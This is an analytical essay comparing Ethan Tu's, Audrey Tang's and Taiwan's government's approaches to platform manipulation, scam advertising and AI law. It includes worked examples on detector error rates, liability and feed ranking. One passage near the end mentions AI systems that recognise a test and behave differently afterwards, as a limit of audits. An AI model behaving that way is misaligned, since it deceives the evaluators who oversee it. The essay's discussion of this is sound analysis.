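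Tu had objected to disguised, coordinated amplification all along, but his remedy changed. In 2022 he wanted the public to see the manipulation and PTT's own moderators to decide what to do about it. By 2026 he wanted companies to remove it or pay. This departs from his earlier position and brings back the danger he had warned about, because a company that must pay for every fake account it misses, but not for the real ones it blocks, will block too many real accounts.

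Meta already wrongly blocks accounts and removes posts without a tax. Lingua Sinica's *Meta Meltdown* describes how Meta's anti-fraud system blocked thousands of Taiwanese influencers, news anchors and film critics, more than 3,300 of whom formed a group to get their accounts back. In another case, Meta removed a post that warned people about job scams, and restored it only after the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, raised the matter. A tax would need a matching penalty for wrongful removals, but Tu has not proposed one.

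The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest platforms assess the risks they create, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. Much of this matches what Tu asked for in 2022, but the DSA does not tax manipulation.

In the same answer, Tu recommended learning from the Biden administration's "AI Bill of Rights." The White House published this blueprint in October 2022. It set out five principles, including that people should know when an automated system affects them and receive an explanation. It created no enforceable rights, and Congress never turned it into law. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and the blueprint was no longer American policy when Tu recommended it in 2026.

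Tu prefers civil society groups to government agencies as evaluators. He expressed this preference when discussing public-private partnerships, and it also underlies his demand for outside checks on platforms. But outside evaluators can have problems too. *Deciding What's True* (Liu, 2026), a thesis on Taiwanese fact-checkers, lists doubts about who funds them, who controls their staffing and whether they choose topics neutrally, and examines their growing closeness to the government. The same questions would arise for Taiwan AI Labs, which already has a detector and would be an obvious candidate to measure manipulation. Even with outside evaluators, a tax would need a public authority to collect it and a court to hear appeals.

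### Could a manipulation tax work?

A carbon tax is fairly easy to run because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and officials can calculate emissions from the fuel a company burns. A tax on manipulation would need a unit, a way to measure it, a rate, and a payer from whom Taiwan can collect, and Tu has specified only the payer.

A tax on views would track the harm more closely than a tax on inauthentic accounts, since a dormant account does no harm while a popular one may do a lot. Ahead of Taiwan's local elections in November 2026, posts from 100 suspected China-linked accounts on Threads drew more than 25 million views, an average of more than 250,000 per account, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). However, fake accounts can also produce views.

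Measuring how many accounts are inauthentic is even harder. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 2 percent, or 20,000, are inauthentic. A detector catches 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 5 percent of real accounts. It flags 18,000 inauthentic accounts and 49,000 of the 980,000 real ones, so 73 percent of the accounts it flags are real. This happens despite the detector's low error rate because real accounts outnumber inauthentic ones by 49 to 1. If the government taxed every flagged account, the platform would pay tax on 67,000 accounts, more than three times the number that are inauthentic.

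Officials could correct for this if they knew the error rates. Let *s* be the share of fake accounts that the detector catches, *f* the share of real accounts that it wrongly flags, and *q* the share of all accounts that it flags. The true share of fakes is then

(q − f) / (s − f)

In the example this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. A tax therefore has one advantage over removal, because nobody has to know which accounts are fake. But an error of one percentage point in the assumed share of real users flagged could cut or raise the bill by more than half. If officials assume the detector flags 5 percent of real users and it actually flags 4 percent, they will calculate that 0.8 percent of accounts are fake. If it actually flags 6 percent, they will calculate 3.2 percent. A company with good lawyers would contest the estimate.

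The companies could count fake accounts more accurately than outsiders because they can see devices, internet addresses and payments, but they would owe more tax for every fake account they found. An independent auditor with access to their data would be a better choice. Even then, lawsuits are likely. Counting users is much easier than counting fake accounts, but in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the supervision fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set its method for counting users.

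A carbon tax ideally matches the damage from each tonne, but nobody has measured the damage from a troll comment. Taiwan could instead charge a platform more than it earns from the content. That would hardly matter for a network that spent $15,000, but it might for scams. According to an internal Meta analysis reported by Reuters (Carrier Management, 2025), being made liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion. That is more than the $7 billion a year it earned worldwide from the riskiest scam advertisements. Meta already charges suspicious advertisers higher rates, which works somewhat like a tax, but Meta keeps the money.

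Tu is right to make the platforms pay, since Taiwan can't bill a troll operator in China. Taiwan also has some power over foreign companies. Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has described advertising rules that make Facebook cover a victim's loss from an unsigned advertisement and let the government slow down connections to a service that doesn't comply. But Washington would resist a new tax. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology companies, and Taiwan depends on the United States for arms.

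The idea is most practical for fraudulent advertising, where the tax can be based on payments in the platform's own financial records. For unpaid troll accounts, whose number is uncertain, fining a company that fails an independent audit seems better than taxing it per account.

### Why Taiwan's platform law failed

Tu told Taiwan Frontlines that Taiwan has struggled to regulate platforms because the big companies often "just don't bother" with its rules. The best test of his claim is the Digital Intermediary Services Act (DISA), which the National Communications Commission, Taiwan's media regulator, drafted in 2022 and modeled on the DSA. The idea came partly from complaints like Tu's. After Facebook banned Chen in 2021, the commission said that rules like the EU's could protect users' freedom of speech on global platforms.

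In *The Shared Challenge of Regulating Online Platforms*, Lin and Yang, two lawyers who opposed the draft, describe its provisions. Platforms would have had to tell users when they removed a post or suspended an account, and consider any objection. They would also have had to disclose who paid for advertisements and report every year on how they complied. The largest platforms would have had to assess the risks their systems posed to society. In return, companies that followed the rules would not have been liable for what their users posted. These duties would have met several of Tu's demands.

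The objections were to the draft's rules on illegal content. The draft required platforms to set up a system for users to report such content, and it let government agencies ask a court to order its removal. While the court was deciding, an agency could order the platform to mark information as possibly untrue. Operators complained about the cost of handling reports. The gaming forum Bahamut feared that people would use them to attack particular targets, and PTT said the draft amounted to telling it to close, according to a news article archived by Cofacts. The two forums objected at a meeting on 18 August 2022, and a day later the commission postponed the next hearing. The commission then withdrew the draft before it reached the legislature. In one survey, 57.1 percent of respondents opposed the draft's approach to illegal content and 27.7 percent supported it. The bill was still delayed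 indefinitely in February 2024, according to *A Study on the Legal System of Digital Service Platform Governance* (Chen, 2024).

This history doesn't fit Tu's explanation well. DISA never became law, so no platform had a chance to ignore it, and one of its best-known opponents was the forum Tu had founded. Large companies did have influence, but they used it by taking part in the debate. 葉 finds in *The Legislative Evolution and Value Contestation of Platform Accountability in Taiwan* that arguments led by the platforms had the advantage, that press coverage was hostile and that the regulator needs to rebuild trust. The American business lobby was still pressing its case two years later, when AmCham Taiwan asked the government in its *2024 digital economy position paper* (2024) to limit platforms' liability for what users post. Hioe (2022) reported at the time of the bill that supporters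 of internet freedom were split over it.

Taiwan's election deepfake rule does not support Tu either. Since 2023, a candidate who appears in a manipulated video can ask the police to examine it and, if they confirm that it is fake, demand its removal within two days. In three years, nobody reported an election deepfake this way. Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, blames the safeguards that legislators built into the procedure to protect free speech. Tu's complaint may fairly describe how Facebook treats Taiwanese users who appeal, but it does not explain why Taiwan lacks a platform law.

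Tu seems to have made no public comment on DISA. The radio interview aired on 7 August 2022, during the consultation, and covers moderation, transparency and PTT at length without mentioning the draft, though he may have recorded it earlier. His view would be useful because he agreed with much of what the draft required and had good reason to sympathise with PTT.

### Regulating structure and leaving content alone

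Some opponents of DISA thought that regulation could be compatible with free speech. Lin and Yang point to a 2006 ruling in which Taiwan's Constitutional Court said that legislators have a duty to prevent information monopolies and keep public discussion open. They accept that platforms have damaged that discussion, but they object that the draft went too far and threatened free speech. Many citizens feared that officials would use it to take down their posts. That fear is reasonable, because the same officials could benefit from having a story that damages them labeled as doubtful.

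Hwang Chao-hwei (黃兆徽), who interviewed Tu for the 2022 radio programme and later joined his lab as an executive, addressed the issue at a Taipei forum in April 2024. She opposed laws that regulate content and wanted structural rules instead, with transparency about platforms' money, algorithms and sources of advertising, Taipei Times reported. She said of troll accounts that "Fake humans should not be granted rights." Most such accounts have a real person behind them, and that person has a right to speak. Hwang argued more carefully that one person who controls hundreds of accounts to sway a discussion violates the spirit of free speech. A law could forbid people from posing as many users while leaving them free to say the same thing once, under one account.

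Her distinction splits DISA roughly in half. The duties relating to advertisers, annual reports, risk assessments and appeals concern structure, while the removal orders and warning labels concern content. A bill with only the structural duties would have avoided the most serious free speech objections. *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, by IORG, a Taiwanese group that studies the information environment, recommends a similar law that would also require the government to disclose its own role in moderation and account takedowns. PTT's complaint would remain unless the duties depended on a platform's size, because a volunteer forum can't handle paperwork designed for Meta.

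Structure and content are also harder to separate than Hwang suggests. Shared devices, common payments and identical working hours are structural signs, but Tu's lab links troll groups to Beijing by how closely their content resembles Chinese state media. If a regulator used that similarity to decide which accounts were inauthentic, a Taiwanese voter who sincerely favoured unification would be more likely to lose an account than one who favoured independence.

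## Where does Tu agree and disagree with Audrey Tang and Taiwan's government?

Audrey Tang (唐鳳) has had far more direct influence on Taiwanese law than Tu. Tang, a programmer and leading contributor to open-source software, joined the cabinet in 2016, according to Doom Debates (2026), a podcast on AI risk. Tang became the country's first digital minister, left office in 2024 and is now cyber ambassador-at-large, a role that involves speaking for Taiwan abroad but not setting policy. Some of Tang's proposals, such as redesigned social media feeds, are personal views.

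### Tang's assemblies and feeds

Tang's main tool is the alignment assembly, a public deliberation in which citizens say how AI should behave or be governed. For a March 2024 assembly on online scams, organisers messaged 200,000 people, and 450 then deliberated online, Tang has said. AI programs listened to groups of about ten and looked for proposals that people of different politics could accept, according to a May 2026 conversation on archive.tw, where Tang publishes transcripts. Organisers read the proposals back to participants and experts. Tang says most participants wanted measures such as digital signatures on political advertisements, platform liability for losses from unsigned ones, and slower connections for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, if it refused liability.

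In *Democratization*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute, Tang (2026) credits the assembly with the anti-fraud law that followed. The government published drafts in May 2024 and the legislature passed them in July. The assembly may have helped by showing that the measures were popular, but few politicians defend scammers, and the government might have written much the same law without it. In TaiwanPlus' *Audrey Tang on Rebuilding Trust in the Digital Age*, Tang says the 450 people were randomly selected. Even if the invitations were random, people chose whether to reply, so the participants may have been unusually interested in politics or trusting of government.

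Tang also wants social media to rank posts differently. In an October 2025 interview on SayIt, another of Tang's transcript sites, Tang traced polarisation to a change about ten years earlier, when platforms stopped showing mainly posts from accounts people followed and began showing whatever kept users on the screen, often something that made them angry. Tang would instead rank posts and explanatory notes more highly when people on both the left and the right approve of them.

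Suppose a feed has 700 readers from one camp and 300 from the other. A partisan post gets likes from 80 percent of the larger camp and 10 percent of the smaller one, or 590 people. A conciliatory post gets likes from 55 percent of each camp, or 550 people. Ranking posts by total likes puts the partisan post first, but ranking them by their approval in whichever camp likes them less puts the conciliatory post first, by 55 percent to 10.

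Tang's feed would promote posts based on agreement rather than accuracy, so a false story that both camps enjoy would spread easily. Someone could also fake agreement by using accounts that pose as members of both camps. The feed would therefore need something like Tu's detector to work safely.

### The anti-fraud law

The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act covers advertising on Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains its terms. Since January 2025, platforms have had to verify who places and who pays for advertisements and disclose this to users. They can verify identities through, for example, a digital signature, a one-time password or a bank account. If the authorities report a suspected scam, the platform must remove or block it within 24 hours and suspend the advertiser's account for a reasonable period.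 Fines start at NT$200,000 and normally go up to NT$10 million. For serious or persistent violations, the government can slow the platform's traffic or block access to it.

Tang describes the liability as broader than it is. On SayIt, Tang said a platform is liable for the full damage when someone falls for an unsigned advertisement, and in another conversation said liability begins when a platform leaves a known scam up for more than 24 hours. According to Winkler Partners, a platform may become jointly liable if it neglects its duties. The victim can then claim the whole loss from the platform, which has to pursue the scammer for a share. But a platform that verifies the advertiser through a bank account and responds promptly to reports may owe nothing, even if the advertisement had no digital signature.

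According to Taipei Times, the digital ministry fined Meta three times in 2025: NT$1 million in May and NT$15 million in June because Facebook had failed to disclose who was behind certain advertisements, and NT$2.5 million in August for slow removal of false advertisements that Taipei's city government had reported. The fines total NT$18.5 million, or about US$617,000. Tang says that fines of almost NT$20 million changed Facebook's behaviour in Taiwan, but the money alone can hardly explain the change. Meta estimated internally that it earned $7 billion a year from its riskiest scam advertisements worldwide, which equals the three fines about every 46 minutes. The threat of liability, or of fines that grow with the number of advertisements, may have mattered more.

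The police thought the ministry was too slow. Taiwan News reported that the Criminal Investigation Bureau criticised the ministry for not penalising Meta, although Facebook had removed more than 38,000 scam advertisements in the first quarter of 2025. The bureau said Meta acted only when someone notified it, which left officers in an "endless loop" of monitoring and reporting.

Tang said in May 2026 that deepfake impersonation scams in Taiwan had fallen by more than 94 percent in 2025. Tang also said in *Democratization* that social media no longer carried any deepfake advertisements, which official figures make hard to believe. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024, and that TikTok had removed 45,063 between October 2025 and March 2026 after reports from the authorities. These totals include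 scams without deepfakes, so they don't refute the 94 percent figure. They also don't measure the law's success, because a platform that searches harder will remove more.

In December 2025 the interior ministry used the law to order a one-year block on the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu, citing about 1,700 fraud cases and the company's failure to cooperate. Tang says that slowing a platform's connection is not censorship because the government doesn't choose which posts to remove. That distinction is fair when the slowdown is brief, but Tang describes a penalty of one percent for each day a platform refuses to comply. After a few months of refusal, the platform's users would be little better off than if it were blocked, because they would lose lawful posts along with the scams.

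The law does little to address unpaid political manipulation. In January 2025 a legislator said Taiwan still needed a legal basis for requiring platforms to remove problematic accounts, Taipei Times reported. The National Security Bureau had flagged 4,371 such accounts on TikTok and 21,000 on Facebook the previous year. The Control Yuan, the government's watchdog, found that the cabinet and its agencies had done too little to assess manipulation on TikTok or to build a lawful system for governing such platforms.

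### The government's AI policy

Taiwan's legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the act puts the National Science and Technology Council in charge and sets out seven principles, including privacy, cybersecurity, transparency and accountability. According to *The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act* (Yu, Hsieh and Liu, 2026), it also requires government bodies to assess the risks of the AI they use and high-risk products to carry warnings. The government must also clarify who is liable for harm from high-risk uses and set up compensation or insurance.

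The Act gives Tu only part of what he wants. He told TaiwanPlus that AI must be "verifiable, traceable, and auditable before you use it." The Act supports evaluation tools and explainable systems, but it doesn't require every developer to pass an audit before release, and it sets no fines. It also lists misleading or false information among the harms the government should prevent. Tu's lab avoids judging whether a story is true, so it would be uneasy with a rule that required officials to make that judgment.

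The Act sets out principles, but what a hospital or bank must do will depend on regulations that ministries have yet to write. When the Act passed, Chuang and Kuo, in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, asked whether the science council or the digital ministry should handle them. According to Morrison Foerster, the digital ministry has issued version 1.0 of a framework for classifying risks, and other agencies are supposed to base their own rules on it. In March 2026, the digital ministry also drafted guidelines on labelling AI-generated content.

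The government also pays for AI development. The science council supports TAIDE, the public language model project, and under the Act, agencies are to promote AI through funding, investment and subsidies. On SayIt, Tang described a National Development Fund strategy of backing more than 150 smaller models for different uses. Tang's reason was that a single model for Taiwan's 20 national languages would feel like one culture colonising the rest. Tu also wants local models, but his main concern is that Chinese or American views will shape the answers AI gives. The government has acted on part of that concern by barring its agencies from using China's DeepSeek since early 2025.

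Taiwan presents its technology abroad as a reason for other democracies to support it. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oltre i chip* (2026), foreign minister Lin Chia-lung discussed Beijing's hybrid warfare and Pax Silica, the US-led AI supply-chain group. In *Taiwán, un socio para salvaguardar la paz y fortalecer la resiliencia* (2026), an article for the Argentine news site Infobae, Lin offered Taiwan as a partner against risks from China. In September 2026, digital minister Lin Yi-jing met officials, think tanks and technology companies in Washington to discuss AI and cybersecurity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026).

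Taiwan's office in Singapore has used the AI Basic Act in the same way. It worked with a technology diplomacy group on Yu and colleagues' report, which offers cooperation with Singapore on compatible methods for testing AI. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting in November 2026, Taiwan's envoy Stan Shih called for human judgment to guide AI, but the Presidential Office announced no funding, targets or timeline, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan's APEC Envoy Calls for Human Judgment in AI Development*. These efforts keep Taiwan in conversations that Beijing tries to exclude it from, but most of the efforts have produced meetings and offers rather than shared systems.

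### The three positions compared

| | Tu | Tang | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Chinese cognitive warfare through fake accounts | Feeds that reward anger, and organised fraud | Chinese hybrid warfare and online fraud |
| Remedy for manipulation | Expose coordinated accounts and, since 2026, have platforms remove them | Prepare the public and favour common ground in feeds | Remove scam advertisements; rules on unpaid fake accounts remain weak |
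| Discipline for platforms | Tax on manipulation | Liability for victims' losses; slower connections | Fines, joint liability and, in serious cases, slowing or blocking |
| Role of citizens | Judge the exposed activity and govern their own forums | Help write rules in assemblies | Take part in consultations and learn about AI |
| International cooperation | Shared warnings and jointly trained models | Shared standards for audits and reporting | Supply-chain agreements and bilateral talks |

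Tu and Tang agree on more than the table shows. Both blame platforms as well as Beijing, and neither wants the government to decide what is true. Tang recommends "pre-bunking", which means explaining manipulation to people before they encounter it. Tu's proposal that governments teach the public how manipulators operate is almost the same.

Tu and Tang differ more over how platforms should handle manipulation. Tang told SayIt, "We don't believe in taking down speech, though we do modulate reach." In 2026 Tu wanted companies to remove as much manipulation as possible. The gap is smaller in practice, because Tang supports a law that makes platforms take down scam advertisements, and Tu wants to target disguised coordination rather than opinion. But Tu's approach would still remove a political troll account's posts, which Tang's would leave up.

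Tu and Tang also favour institutions that give citizens different kinds of power. Tu's model, PTT, lets users choose who governs one forum, so it is better suited to running a community. Tang's alignment assemblies are better suited to preparing a law. An assembly lets a small group advise on a rule for the whole country, but its members are unelected and the legislature can ignore them. One might have helped with DISA, Taiwan's abandoned platform bill, whose drafters discovered the strongest objections only after publishing it.

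Tang's proposal for international cooperation is easier to carry out than Tu's. Tang wants democracies to share standards for auditing AI, reporting problems, recording the origin of synthetic media and buying systems without depending on one supplier. Each country could keep its own laws. Tu's proposal, federated learning, would also need partners to agree on a data format and a coordinator. But shared standards alone can't produce a medical model that no country has enough data to train by itself, so the two proposals would work well together.

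In a recorded conversation on 14 November 2018, *2018-11-14 與 AILabs 杜奕瑾對談*, Tang and Tu discussed how government departments could use the same data for different purposes, such as checking street parking or planning land use. They do not appear to have argued publicly over platform regulation, and Tu's support for a tax does not necessarily mean he rejects Tang's liability rules.

### Proven losses or manipulated traffic

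Tang's liability is much easier to measure than Tu's tax. A scam victim can show a bank transfer, and the platform has a record of the advertisement. The court must still establish that the advertisement caused the loss and that the platform neglected a duty, but it doesn't need to estimate how many of a million accounts are fake. The victim also has a reason to provide the evidence.

Whether liability deters a platform depends on how many victims recover their money. Let *r* be what the platform earns from a scam advertisement, *L* the victims' total loss and *p* the share of that loss that they recover from the platform. Carrying the advertisement costs the platform more than it earns only if

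pL > r

For example, suppose the advertisement earns the platform $1,000 and costs victims $50,000. The platform still profits if victims recover less than 2 percent of their losses, which can happen because some are too ashamed to sue or never learn who showed them the advertisement. Fines can make up for these missing lawsuits because a regulator needs to prove only the breach, whether or not a victim comes forward.

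Liability for proven losses doesn't cover most political manipulation. If fake accounts persuade a voter that the United States will abandon Taiwan, the voter has no provable loss to sue over. Tu's tax addresses this problem, but fake traffic is hard to count, and its damage is even harder to price. Tang would extend liability and real-name rules to all paid posts on platforms that reach more than 5 percent of the population. That would make hidden sponsors easier to find but would miss trolls who just write comments.

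Tang has a different proposal with the same measurement problem as Tu's. Like Tu, Tang compares online harm to carbon dioxide, and wants to measure "polarization per minute", or PPM, a play on parts per million. Tang suggested in *Democratization* that a country could keep a foreign AI model out of schools and workplaces until it stopped causing such harm. But Tang gave no formula for polarisation, and a heated argument about a real scandal could raise the number as much as a foreign campaign. For a regulator, enforcing a limit on polarisation would be even harder than counting fake accounts.

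Taiwan already has the law it needs to pursue paid fraud, and enforcing it well would do more good than replacing it with a tax. Neither Tang's liability proposal nor Tu's tax proposal is ready to use against unpaid manipulation.

### How they see advanced AI

In 2023 Tang signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that called for treating the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Tang later expressed pride in signing early, but wanted the public, rather than a handful of experts, to help discover and reduce AI's harms. In January 2026 Tang debated extinction risk on Doom Debates. A month later, in *Democratization*, Tang said that in Taiwan "we do not talk about future extinction risk" and that people there discuss the fraud they face now.

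These positions are compatible, because a person can take extinction seriously and still think that a public assembly should begin with a harm its members recognise. A country could also learn from dealing with fraud how to hold AI companies accountable for damage. But that experience is of limited use against an extinction risk, because assigning liability after the harm would be too late.

Tang's broader answer is to spread control over AI. Tang said on SayIt that "we, the people, are already the superintelligence we're looking for" and that communities should tune small models to their own needs. Graham's *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine* uses the image of a bigger steering wheel. Small models would make Taiwan less dependent on a few companies, but they wouldn't stop those companies from building more powerful systems. Tang therefore also works with leading AI developers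 on their model specifications, which set out how a model should behave, and wants them to show how public complaints change those documents. This gives the public a voice, but developers still decide whether to act on the complaints.

Tu sounds more confident. He told TaiwanPlus in October 2025 that "AI will not replace humans because humans will be the boss of AI." He was talking mainly about music, creativity and everyday work, so the remark isn't a considered reply to the extinction statement. In the same interview he said people must be able to verify and audit AI before using it, which suggests that he doesn't think human control is automatic.

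Audits work well for catching a medical model that misreads X-rays, since an examiner can compare its answers with known diagnoses. They give less assurance about a system that can recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. Tu's standard would have to cover such systems to support his confidence about more advanced AI. Tang's assemblies have the same problem, because citizens can decide what a system should do without being able to tell whether it will do it.

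### Tu's ties with government

Tu works with the government he wants to advise. His lab founded its federated learning alliance with government agencies. It also helped the health authorities build Taiwan Social Distancing, a phone app that warned people who had been near someone with Covid-19. La Razón reported that a former science and technology minister is one of the lab's directors.

Such ties are normal for a research organisation that works on public health, and they help explain how Tu can organise hospitals on a scale that an outsider could not. They don't show that officials influence the lab's findings. But the lab depends on the goodwill of officials for some of its most important projects, and its research on manipulation often describes attacks on the governing party. Readers have reason to wonder whether it would publish a result that seriously embarrassed its partners.

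There is some evidence that it would. The lab's 2024 election data exposed fake accounts that helped the DPP as well as those that attacked it. Publishing those results a few days before or after a close election would have been inconvenient for a partisan organisation. A harder test would come if the government used the lab's detector to tax platforms, since the government would then be the lab's customer and the lab would have a reason to defend its count.

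The ties could also harm the lab if the opposition wins the presidency in 2028. A KMT government might distrust an organisation that had spent years linking criticism of the DPP to Beijing, and end projects unrelated to elections. The political dispute would then also harm hospitals that had built their systems around the lab's software.
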